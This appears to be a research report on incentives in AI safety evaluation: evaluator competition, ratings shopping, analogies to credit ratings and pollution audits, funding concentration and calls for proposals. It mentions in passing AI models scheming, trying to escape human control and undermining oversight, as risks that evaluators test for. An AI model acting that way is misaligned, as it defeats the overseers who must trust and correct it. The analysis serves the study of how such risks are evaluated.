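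## Whether competition between assessors raises or lowers standards

Groups that assess the same few companies may compete for contracts, early access to models, donations or press coverage. The effect on standards depends largely on whether a company can replace an assessor it dislikes. A company that chooses its third-party evaluators, pays them or controls their access can favour lenient ones. It has far less power over raters such as SaferAI, which grade published documents without being invited. Those raters have other audiences to please, and competition may tempt them to give harsh or oversimplified grades that make news.

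### How rivalry could produce leniency

The argument that competition starts a "race to the bottom" has four premises:

1. A company benefits from a favourable assessment, perhaps because a law or a customer requires one.
2. It can choose between evaluators and has some idea which are lenient.
3. Evaluators need the company's money or cooperation.
4. People who rely on the assessment can't tell a lenient evaluator from a strict one.

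If all four are true, the company picks the most lenient evaluator. Strict evaluators then lose work and have to relax their standards or close, even if nobody lies or takes a bribe.

In an online discussion about teams that evaluate AI models, one contributor asked whether having more of them would start a race to lower standards. The contributor suggested that if governments required a certificate from an approved evaluator before a company could release a model or train it past a certain point, lenient evaluators might win more business. In a more hopeful scenario, companies want evaluators to find problems, because a failure after release would hurt their share price or because they take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Evaluators would then compete to find the most problems, but the contributor worried that the problems easiest to find might not be the rare, catastrophic ones.

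The two scenarios differ in whether a company wants to pass because it needs a certificate or wants to hear about faults because it fears an accident. One reply called a race to lower standards plausible but said that people in the field seemed confident it wouldn't happen, perhaps because companies wanted good tests and few groups offered them. Another argued that a single evaluator was unlikely to keep its monopoly and that rival teams would develop better methods, so the task was to design good incentives.

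### The terms AI companies set

AI companies choose their evaluators from a small pool. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the forum's member developers decide when to bring in outside evaluators and how deeply those evaluators test. Few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly because it had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. An evaluator that turns down work has little reason to win clients through leniency. Evaluators would have more reason to be lenient if many more entered the field.

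The fourth premise looks stronger. The Frontier Model Forum reports that evaluators have no shared technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare.

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their ties to the outsiders who had tested their models before release, and the answers provide some evidence on the third premise. OpenAI named CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. It named the same three, plus Apollo Research and the testing firms Irregular and SecureBio, as having no governance ties. OpenAI did not explain why it left the last three off the other lists, but the most likely reason is that it paid them for testing. Yet OpenAI had named all six in its answer to an earlier question, which was only about testers without financial or governance ties.

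In the published survey, Google DeepMind said that it pays evaluators for their time, checks their independence and ensures that payment does not depend on their conclusions. This should stop it from paying less for unfavourable conclusions, but does not stop it from hiring a different evaluator next time. The survey has no answer from Anthropic or Meta about their ties to evaluators, though both reported outside testing. Z.ai reported no outside testing.

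Evaluators that take no fee still need a company's permission to test an unreleased model. OpenAI gives all its outside assessors free use of its models and does not consider this a financial incentive, since they use the credits mainly for the evaluations. That seems fair with respect to money, but a group whose reputation depends on early access has a reason to avoid annoying the company that grants it. The survey contains no sign that any company has punished a critical evaluator, although companies would be unlikely to disclose this.

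A company can also get a mild verdict from a strict evaluator by limiting the evaluator's access. OpenAI gave at least one evaluator a version of its model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, while Google DeepMind went no further than switching off safety filters. When the survey asked about the longest continuous access an evaluator had before release, both published answers were "more than two weeks", although the options included more than three and more than five weeks.

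Companies also have considerable control over publication. OpenAI's evaluators may freely publish their tests of a released model, but need approval to publish pre-release results. METR published such results and stated that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both make the final decision on what their own model documentation includes about outside tests.

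### When a company can pick the best result

Ratings shopping means seeking several ratings and using the most favourable. It can inflate published ratings even if every rater is honest. Let s and r again be the standard deviation of each rater's errors and the correlation between two raters' errors, and suppose that the errors are normally distributed. A company obtains k ratings and publishes only the highest. On average, the published rating is too high by

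s√(1 − r) × mₖ,

where mₖ is the expected value of the highest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The part of the error that all raters share moves every rating equally, so it gives the company nothing to choose between. The separate part has a standard deviation of s√(1 − r), and the company picks the rater for whom it happens to be highest. The table gives the result in multiples of s.

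| Ratings obtained | r = 0 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.52 |

If assessors' errors are independent, the average of several ratings is more accurate than a single rating. But a company that publishes only its best rating will tend to choose one that errs in its favour, which biases the published rating upwards. The bias disappears if the company has to publish every rating it obtains.

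Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp developed a theory of ratings shopping in 2009. As Becker and Milbourn (2011) summarise it in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, more complex assets lead to more shopping and a systematic bias in the ratings that investors see, and competition between raters makes this worse. Advanced AI models also leave room for disagreement, as METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon showed. A company that wanted its model to look less dangerous would prefer an evaluator who reported the lowest estimate.

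There is some evidence that issuers shop for favourable ratings in structured finance, where banks bundle loans and sell them as securities. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* covers a period when the established rating agencies had very poor reputations and new ones were entering the market. The new agencies gave higher ratings than the established ones, and the established agencies' ratings were higher where issuers shopped more.

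Shopping for ratings works only if a company can keep the worse ones unpublished. An AI company may be able to do this with tests of an unreleased model, but after the release other groups can test the public version and publish what they find.

### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of corporate bonds. These ratings tell investors how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the rated companies pay most of the agencies' fees. A third agency, Fitch, issued less than a tenth of the ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could compare industries to see how its growth affected ratings by Moody's and S&P.

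When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), S&P's ratings of companies in that industry rose as much as if one company in five had moved up a step, for example from A− to A. With more controls for companies' finances, the estimate fell to about one in nine. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

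Ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated "investment grade". Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn doubt that shopping explains this, because S&P and Moody's rate almost all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. They think competition weakened the agencies' concern for their reputations. An agency that expects large future profits has a strong reason not to risk its reputation to please one client, but that reason weakens if a rival is going to take some of those profits.

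Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else could have raised ratings where it grew. Becker and Milbourn checked several possibilities, such as industries' profits and demand for credit, and found no link with Fitch's share. But when Bae, Kang and Wang controlled for unobserved industry effects in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Their result casts doubt on the claim that Fitch's growth inflated ratings, though it does not directly contradict the finding about defaults.

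Some AI evaluators, like credit rating agencies, take money from the companies they assess. The reputational explanation fits AI evaluators less well, though. METR, for example, is funded mainly by donations and has no large profits for a rival to erode. Apollo Research is a closer match because it is now a for-profit company.

The speed of feedback may matter more. Rating agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature, so investors are slow to discover a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition had good effects on stock analysts, who make short-term predictions. In AI evaluation, the speed of feedback varies. If an evaluator misses an easy way round a model's safeguards, users may expose the mistake within days of release, but a wrong conclusion that a model would never try to escape human control may go unnoticed for years. Competition is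 therefore more likely to improve tests of safeguards than tests for scheming.

### A newcomer with stricter standards

In 2002 the chief executive of Moody's warned American regulators that new agencies tend to attract clients by offering higher ratings. But S&P offered lower ratings when it began rating insurers in the late 1980s, a time when A.M. Best was almost the only agency rating American insurers' ability to pay claims.

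*Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) studies S&P's entry into the market for rating insurers. It uses insurers' accounts to estimate their chances of becoming insolvent within a year. From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer that requested an S&P rating had a 56% lower chance than the average insurer rated by A.M. Best, yet the two agencies' average ratings were similar. When both agencies rated the same insurer, they agreed 57.7% of the time. S&P gave the lower rating in 38.3% of cases and the higher one in 4.0%. This comparison depends on how the agencies' scales are matched, but the paper reports similar results with other ways of matching them.

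Doherty and colleagues explain that insurers paid for a stricter second opinion because A.M. Best put insurers of quite different quality into the same broad grade. The best insurers in a grade looked no safer than the worst, so they gained by passing a harder test. A.M. Best responded to the competition by disclosing more information, and in 1992 it split its top grade, A+, into A++ and A+.

AI ratings have similarly broad grades. In the latest AI Safety Index, for example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C despite different scores. OpenAI might welcome a stricter or finer test that showed the difference, but only if somebody rewarded it for the result. Insurers were rewarded for high ratings, because companies buying insurance usually require them and many brokers won't recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A−. It isn't clear that buyers of AI models are nearly as demanding.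 S&P also had to protect a reputation built over decades of rating bonds, which a new AI evaluator would not have.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The rules already barred auditors from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could be disqualified for false reports.

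*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on 473 plants. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

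Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

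The experiment did not test whether fewer auditors would be better, because dozens of firms continued to offer audits. Plants under the new system could no longer choose between them. Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

Much as in the old system, AI companies choose which evaluators to invite. Payment is more mixed, because governments and donors fund some of the main evaluators. Random checks are largely missing. The Frontier Model Forum describes outsiders repeating developers' tests, but usually only when a result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

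Participants in the online discussion proposed rough equivalents of two of the Gujarat reforms. One was to send evaluators a mix of real models and models with planted flaws, without revealing which were which. This would show which evaluators miss problems, but someone might release a flawed model by accident, and evaluators might guess which model was the real one. The other was to make evaluators pay compensation if they missed a fault that later caused harm. Its proposer admitted that this would be no use after a catastrophe that left nobody to compensate.

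Checking an assessor's work is also harder for AI than for pollution. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but no accepted instrument can show which of two evaluators is right when they disagree about whether a model is scheming.

### Raters that nobody invited

Independent raters can improve the work of raters paid by the companies they assess. Egan-Jones, an American credit rating agency, sells its ratings to investors, while S&P is paid by the companies it rates. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began covering the same companies. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers also disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their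 companies. Public AI ratings might have a similar effect, but the organisations that produce them can't check an evaluator's tests of an unreleased model.

Investors can bias a rater too. Regulators let insurers hold less capital against better-rated bonds, so an insurer would like a bond with both a high yield and a good rating. The Oxford Business Law Blog's *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) reports that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, especially those that insurers usually buy. Its record was also not clearly better than that of agencies paid by issuers. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

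An extra rating can waste resources even if it is accurate. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a theoretical model in which agencies paid by investors produce better ratings but reduce overall welfare, because they spend resources on redundant information.

Unsolicited ratings can also serve as advertising. In 1991 S&P began assessing insurers from public data without their consent, and gave none of them a rating above BBB. Doherty and colleagues note that these ratings gave insurance buyers little information about individual companies but made S&P known as an alternative to A.M. Best. An AI rater that also sold advice or testing would have a similar reason to give low marks to companies that weren't yet clients.

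AI raters without such a business still need readers and donors. A journalist can report a letter grade in one line, but not 65 scores with a reason for each. If press coverage helps a rater raise money or influence companies, competing raters have an incentive to lead with their simplest and most alarming findings. For example, the headline of the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 press release was about Google DeepMind falling behind OpenAI. AI Lab Watch disagreed with that order. But a rater with no competitors would also want attention, so this example can't show that rivalry caused the choice of headline.

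Raters that want companies to answer questions, such as the Future of Life Institute, risk losing that cooperation if they grade harshly. The institute's grades have not steadily fallen so far. The seven companies in both the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 editions averaged 1.40 in the first and 1.47 in the second, although the panel could have become stricter while the companies improved.

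## How donors and field-building produce overlap

Donors and governments pay for much of the work of assessing AI safety, so overlap depends partly on what they fund. It also depends on field-building, the enlarging of a research field through training, new organisations and grants. Similar projects could multiply because a few funders share the same views, because a call for proposals draws many teams to one subject, or because people who finish a training programme all need a manageable first project. Founders may also get more credit than employees, and donors may prefer work with a visible result, such as a score. Funders' statements and records support some of these explanations, but others are mostly plausible guesses.

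### The 2023 case for more organisations

Some overlap is deliberate. *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023) argued that the field needed many more organisations, even if some started by repeating other people's work. Hobbhahn had recently founded Apollo Research and admitted to being biased.

His main premise was that far more capable people wanted to work on AI safety than existing organisations could hire. He put the gap at 2 to 20 times the available places. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one included people who would need up to half a year and good mentoring. He had no formal method and based the estimate on Apollo's own applicants, good candidates whom other employers and training programmes had rejected, and conversations with people who were hiring. This can overstate the gap, because someone rejected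 by five organisations may be counted five times. One commenter wondered why salaries were so high if good candidates were plentiful.

Hobbhahn thought new organisations would do the field little harm. Many of their employees would otherwise do no safety work, and some might instead help technology companies make AI more capable. If an organisation failed, its staff could take their new skills elsewhere. Some people worried that new groups would keep talent away from the safety teams at large AI companies. Hobbhahn replied that those companies had more money, computing power and prestige, so they could probably hire anyone they wanted.

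Hobbhahn also wanted the field to grow quickly. He assumed that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The Manhattan Project had about 130,000 workers and the Apollo programme 400,000, so matching them would take roughly three tenfold increases. Someone who expected transformative AI in about 2040 could allow five years for each increase. Hobbhahn expected it by 2033 or earlier and wanted most of the growth at the start, so he proposed a tenfold increase every two years. He doubted that existing organisations could expand that fast. The comparison is shaky, because even if alignment is as hard as a Moon landing, 400,000 people may not be able to work on it usefully.

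Hobbhahn suggested starting groups of up to five people with grants of $100,000 to $300,000 per person to cover about a year of research, so a full team would cost at most $1.5 million. For the first year or so, a team would not need its own research plan. It could replicate other people's work, extend it, or take on projects that established organisations wanted to hand over. The main purpose would be to train the team, so some of this work would probably repeat results that nobody doubted.

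He answered five common objections:

| Objection | Hobbhahn's answer |
|---|---|
| The field lacks good research plans, not organisations | People can learn to lead research, and can begin with someone else's plan |
| There are too few mentors | Many fairly junior people could mentor others, and new organisations would give them the chance |
| There are too few operations staff | Many want to move into AI safety, and outside organisations can help |
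| A new group might end up speeding up dangerous AI | Groups with less than about $50 million probably can't train leading models, and funders can choose trustworthy leaders |
| A few exceptional people do most of the valuable work | Nobody can reliably identify them in advance, and they achieve more with a team |

Commenters discussed expanding existing organisations instead. One had favoured this until people who worked at them explained how hard it was. Large organisations change direction slowly, and one team's mistakes can damage the reputation of the others. Another commenter preferred new teams inside existing organisations, because every independent group is another place where dangerous information could leak.

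A senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, evidently Ajeya Cotra, also replied that it wanted to spend more on AI safety and was open to funding some new organisations, but lacked the staff to assess every plausible proposal. The officer was the only person there who worked mainly on grants for technical research, and had deliberately put off inviting open applications. Open Philanthropy had also found that new organisations, particularly those with young or inexperienced founders, often led to complications that academic and career grants did not. It therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to retrain or do a PhD.

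### From too few jobs to too few people

The field has far more money now than in 2023, when Hobbhahn estimated that its main funders gave somewhere in the high tens of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

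The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for other funders too. Many are guesses from public information, and some money may appear twice because funders give to one another. These are the larger ones, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
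| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint platform for funders | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own, probably because the two count different sets of grants.

As funding grew, the shortage seems to have reversed. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving saw more promising projects than people to work on them, and its call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, described top talent as the bottleneck. If so, Hobbhahn's claim that new organisations have little downside is weaker than it was in 2023, because a new evaluator is now more likely to hire someone another safety group would have employed. But "top talent" is a narrower group than Hobbhahn had in mind, and the field could be short of experienced leaders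 while still turning away many capable junior candidates.

### Encouragement to found

Coefficient Giving has also become much keener on new organisations. Project Tailwind includes talent scouts and a bounty for people who refer successful founders. According to *Open Thread 451*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the project offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Even the $2 million limit is more than the most Hobbhahn proposed for a team of five. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

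These offers show that a major funder now pays people to found organisations, but not that people found them for the prestige or choose subjects that others already cover. Hobbhahn advised almost everyone with a job at an existing organisation to stay there. Coefficient Giving aims Tailwind at basic problems "that no one owns" and publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see. The list should steer founders away from crowded subjects, although two founders might choose the same item.

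Donors also give large sums to existing organisations. Coefficient Giving staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and plans to expand its benchmarking.

New organisations can also be quite different. The incubator Catalyze Impact has presented a group that includes Anchor Research, which evaluates whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks. Others in the group build tools for controlling AI, look for biologically inspired ways to align it, or run fellowships for employees of AI companies.

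### A few funders with similar views

Coefficient Giving provided nearly three quarters of the listed money in 2025 and will provide a little over half in 2026, according to the bulletin. A dominant funder could choose to fund a wide variety of work, so concentrated funding produces similar projects only if the funder's interests are narrow or other donors follow its lead.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research that its topics were biased towards areas its own assessors knew. In a 2023 discussion, a manager of another fund had the impression that donors with a similar outlook often took cues from Open Philanthropy, saved their money or funded "obviously safe" projects. The manager thought they lacked either the technical expertise or the nerve to back projects that Open Philanthropy would not.

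Training may reinforce shared views. Coefficient Giving funds MATS, a research mentorship programme. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for fellows who will help Coefficient Giving investigate grants and plan new organisations. Some future grantmakers will therefore learn the job from the field's largest donor. They may well pick up its preferences, but the advertisement doesn't show that they do.

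In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that a few funders with the same idea of a good organisation decided which AI safety policy groups to start, and that people then copied the successful ones. Many groups ended up doing some research, publicising it and lobbying on the basis of it, while holding similar views on the same wide range of issues. Leicht thinks the problem was too few groups that specialised or belonged clearly to one political side, not too few groups or too little money overall.

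His main worry is the political risk that when outsiders see all the groups as one movement, a mistake by one hurts the rest. His example is SB 1047, a California bill to regulate advanced AI. Some groups campaigned hard for it, and when the campaign backfired, most of the others suffered too.

Leicht offers observations and does not count organisations or compare their grants. He also attributes the similarity partly to the movement's start in a small circle of people who shared unusual beliefs about AI. They might have built similar organisations whoever had funded them. His essay is about policy groups, and raters and evaluators may have developed differently because they have technical work to divide up and companies to deal with.

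In a later essay, *The Flood* (2026), Leicht predicts that new donors from AI companies will find only a handful of established policy groups able to use their money. Larger groups build contacts and a track record, which help them raise more money. This could reduce overlap, since a few organisations would grow instead of many similar ones appearing, but the range of views might stay just as narrow.

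Shared funding also affects how much outsiders trust evaluators. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, notes that many prominent evaluators share funders with supposedly independent policy groups that want governments to rely on evaluations. Opponents can portray these groups as lobbying for their sister organisations' income. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary businesses, less attached to the cause, and that governments or civil society groups hire them. If AI companies hired them instead, evaluators would have the same incentive to be lenient as credit rating agencies.

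Even donors who disagree about what to fund may run out of money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that funders such as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, had a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. That is only about 2% of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's fortune and the couple's foundation. Newer money depends more directly on AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of donations to the companies' stock market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. If AI share prices collapsed, two similar evaluators with different donors might both lose their funding, so a second evaluator would be less useful as insurance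 than it looks.

### What calls for proposals attract

A call for proposals can quickly shift a funder's money towards one subject. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) found $28 million in technical AI safety grants for 2024 in the funder's grant database. Evaluations and benchmarks got 68% of this, mostly through that call. Grants for all other technical work were on course to fall from $62 million in 2022 to about $11 million.

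The analysis classified most grants by name alone and includes a warning about errors. It also counted far less money than the $168 million that Coefficient Giving later reported for 2024, though that total includes security and field-building. The 68% figure therefore covers only part of the funder's work in one year.

Projects on the same popular subject can still be quite different. By early 2025, government institutes had tested models before release with several benchmarks from the 2023 call, including Cybench, which tests hacking, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills for biological research. Safety benchmarks for agents have multiplied since that call, but agents have also become much more capable and popular, so the timing alone can't show how many of those benchmarks the call produced.

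In early 2025 Open Philanthropy opened another call, for work on capability evaluations. Promises like those in companies' safety frameworks depend on accurate tests of what models can do, and Open Philanthropy thought the existing tests were not good enough. Its shorter announcement, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, added that better tests could help settle disagreements about risk, many of which are about what AI will be able to do.

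The call asked for three kinds of work:

- **Harder benchmarks for agents.** High scores had to be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Most existing tests could at best show that it couldn't. The tasks would probably need to challenge world-class experts and take them days. Open Philanthropy was most interested in AI research, hacking, adapting to hostile environments, and abilities that could undermine human oversight, such as scheming.
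- **Better science of evaluation.** Researchers might study how abilities grow with computing power, or whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones.
- **Better access and tools for outside evaluators.** One idea was for companies to prove facts about a model without handing it over.

Grants would typically range from $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years.

Open Philanthropy steered applicants mainly by subject and difficulty. It pointed out that existing benchmarks covered only some risks and that models had nearly mastered several of those benchmarks. It encouraged applicants to use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, and to convert good existing tests to run on it, which would save other teams from building their own versions. It also wanted more rigorous measurements of models on leading benchmarks, which could include useful replication. But none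 of its criteria for new benchmarks concerned how many other teams were building something similar. It didn't plan to give feedback on most initial applications, so two teams with the same idea might not have found out about each other.

Existing evaluators had some influence on the call. Hobbhahn and Irving, then at UK AISI, both commented on drafts. They knew the gaps well, but new teams may have ended up with much the same idea as existing evaluators of what was worth testing.

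Open Philanthropy gave clearer preferences in its 2025 call for technical safety research, on which it expected to spend about $40 million. It marked eight of 21 topics as favourites and three as having a high bar. It explicitly tried to avoid crowding in one topic, finding out which concepts a model represents internally, by asking for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which were already the most widely studied method. However, the high-bar topics included entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. Open Philanthropy didn't say that these topics were crowded, and a high bar for new approaches would tend to push applicants towards established ones.

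Other funders' calls for proposals have produced both similar projects and varied ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects chosen from over 100 proposals, and at least two of the chosen projects are on AI and cybersecurity. Morgan State University planned to compare people's performance in cyber operations with and without AI, while the University of Illinois planned to test agents that can operate a computer. Judging by their titles, the two projects overlap in subject but address different questions. UK AISI received over 800 applications for alignment research from 466 institutions and funded 60 projects in fields from mathematics to economics. A call can attract many applicants without producing many similar projects if it is open to different disciplines and the funder selects for variety.

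Funders keep issuing new calls for proposals. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service and included measuring risk among its suggested topics (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

### First projects for newcomers

People new to AI safety need projects they can finish in a few months and show to employers. A small benchmark fits well, because they can write some tasks, run several models on them and publish the results. If many newcomers reason this way, they will produce many similar benchmarks.

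The evidence for this is indirect. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reports that MATS was training more than 100 people a year, and that graduates of MATS and similar programmes had contributed to work on evaluations, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the risk of losing control of AI. It does not show how many graduates began with a benchmark, or how many of those benchmarks resembled existing ones.

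If newcomers had few suitable projects to choose from, some would repeat each other's work by chance. If 100 newcomers each picked one of 20 projects at random, about 80 would pick one that someone had already taken. In Scherer's simulation, which had 100 projects, the figure was about 36. A shared list of beginners' projects could therefore lead to a lot of repetition unless someone kept track of who had taken what.

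Repetition by beginners can still be useful if their supervisors choose the right work to repeat. For example, a trainee who reran the AgentDojo tests would practise the same skills as one who built another small benchmark, and the result would matter to other researchers.

### Work that donors can see

Donors often have little time to judge research, which may give an advantage to projects with obvious results. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) describes how the blogger Zvi, when recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, worked well beyond the required hours but still couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Oliver Habryka, who announced Lightcone Commons, complains in a passage quoted in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) that information about applicants is scattered and that applicants have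 an incentive to promote themselves aggressively.

A published score is easy to find and understand, so it might well help an applicant. This is an inference, because neither Zvi nor Habryka reports that donors prefer scores. Zvi told readers to back organisations they thought better than those on his list, especially obscure ones or ones whose value is hard to see. AI Lab Watch is a partial counterexample, since it launched without funding even though it had a simple score for every company.

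Publicity may influence which tests evaluators run. Leicht argues that evaluators have an incentive to look for frightening new abilities, because these attract media coverage. AI companies can benefit too, since a model that seems capable of hacking or scheming also seems impressive. How often a model would misbehave is harder to turn into news, and Leicht thinks a headline about a 1% rate is almost as good as one about 50%. If he is right, evaluators will concentrate on showing that models can do something alarming and neglect careful measurement of how often they do it. He argues from incentives and examples, not from a count of what evaluators publish.

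Leicht also worries that people get used to ignoring worrying evaluation results when companies release the models anyway. Several groups raising the same alarm could make this worse if none of them says whether it applies to the current model or to future ones. He wants each set of results to lead to a clear recommendation about release, perhaps from a neutral body that combines several evaluators' findings.

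### Whether evaluations became the default project

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations* (2026) goes further and argues that evaluations have done harm. Its author advises ControlAI, a campaign group, and suggests that donors fund it or similar groups instead. The essay describes evaluations as the main project for people who want to combine technical work with policy, and names Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI as leading examples.

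The 2024 grant count gives this description some support, at least for one funder, but more recent grants fit it less well. Coefficient Giving singled out four AI safety grants in September 2026, and only Epoch AI's was mainly for measurement. The others went to Redwood Research, Resolution and a new institute for mathematicians.

The essay argues that evaluations help only if government rules stop companies from building or releasing dangerous systems, and that no such rules exist. As far as its author knew, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to delay or restrict a model. The author also objects that evaluators let companies continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous, and thinks companies should instead have to prove that their research won't cause human extinction.

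Its last main argument is that evaluators aren't independent. They rely on AI companies for access, test the companies' models for free and list the companies as partners. Many of the evaluators' senior staff used to work at the companies. Unnamed insiders told the author that they couldn't criticise companies publicly without losing access. That would be a serious problem, but readers can't check the insiders' claim.

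Commenters challenged the claim about rules. One listed laws in the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Texas, and believed that evaluators' work had helped get such laws passed. Another pointed out that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires external evaluations for models that pose systemic risks. Several argued that lawmakers find it easier to require tests that already exist, so someone has to develop them first. The commenters corrected the essay on a point of fact, but none of them named a release that an outside evaluation had stopped.

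On the burden of proof, one commenter replied that in countries such as the US an activity is usually legal until legislators restrict it, so campaigners have to make their case first. American drug companies didn't have to prove that their products were both safe and effective until 1962, after a scandal and decades of weaker rules. The commenter hoped that evaluators could lay similar groundwork for AI. Another commenter partly agreed with the essay, saying that even a truthful report that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may leave people complacent, and that they may later wish someone had pressed them to act sooner.

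The essay also claims that evaluations take money and attention from campaigns for regulation. That is true only if the money or people would otherwise have gone to those campaigns, and the essay offers no evidence that they would have. Leicht's account of policy groups suggests another difficulty. If only a few of them can absorb large donations, moving money from evaluators to campaigns might mostly enlarge organisations with similar views.

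The argument about independence drew mixed replies. One commenter said that expertise is rare, that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, and that critics should judge evaluators by what they do. Another thought the social ties were a weakness and wanted a competent evaluator from outside the circle around the AI companies. At least one funder has shown interest in something similar. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a funding call worth about $10 million, suggests that countries other than the US and China could act as independent evaluators. Such an evaluator would overlap with existing ones in the models it tested, but staff with a different background might notice problems the others had missed.

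## How the groups coordinate and divide the work

Funders seldom tell applicants in their calls for proposals who else is working on a subject, so assessors mostly have to find out for themselves. The loosest way for groups to coordinate is to tell one another their plans. They can also share tests and results, adopt common standards, agree who does what, or hand some decisions to a joint body. Tighter coordination can prevent more duplicated work, but it takes more staff time and tends to make the groups' mistakes more alike.

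### Knowing who is doing what

Nobody appears to publish a list of which groups are testing which risks in which models. METR lists its own reports, and Li and colleagues counted how many agent benchmarks focus on each of ten risks, but both cover only finished work, and a team choosing its next project also needs to know what others have started.

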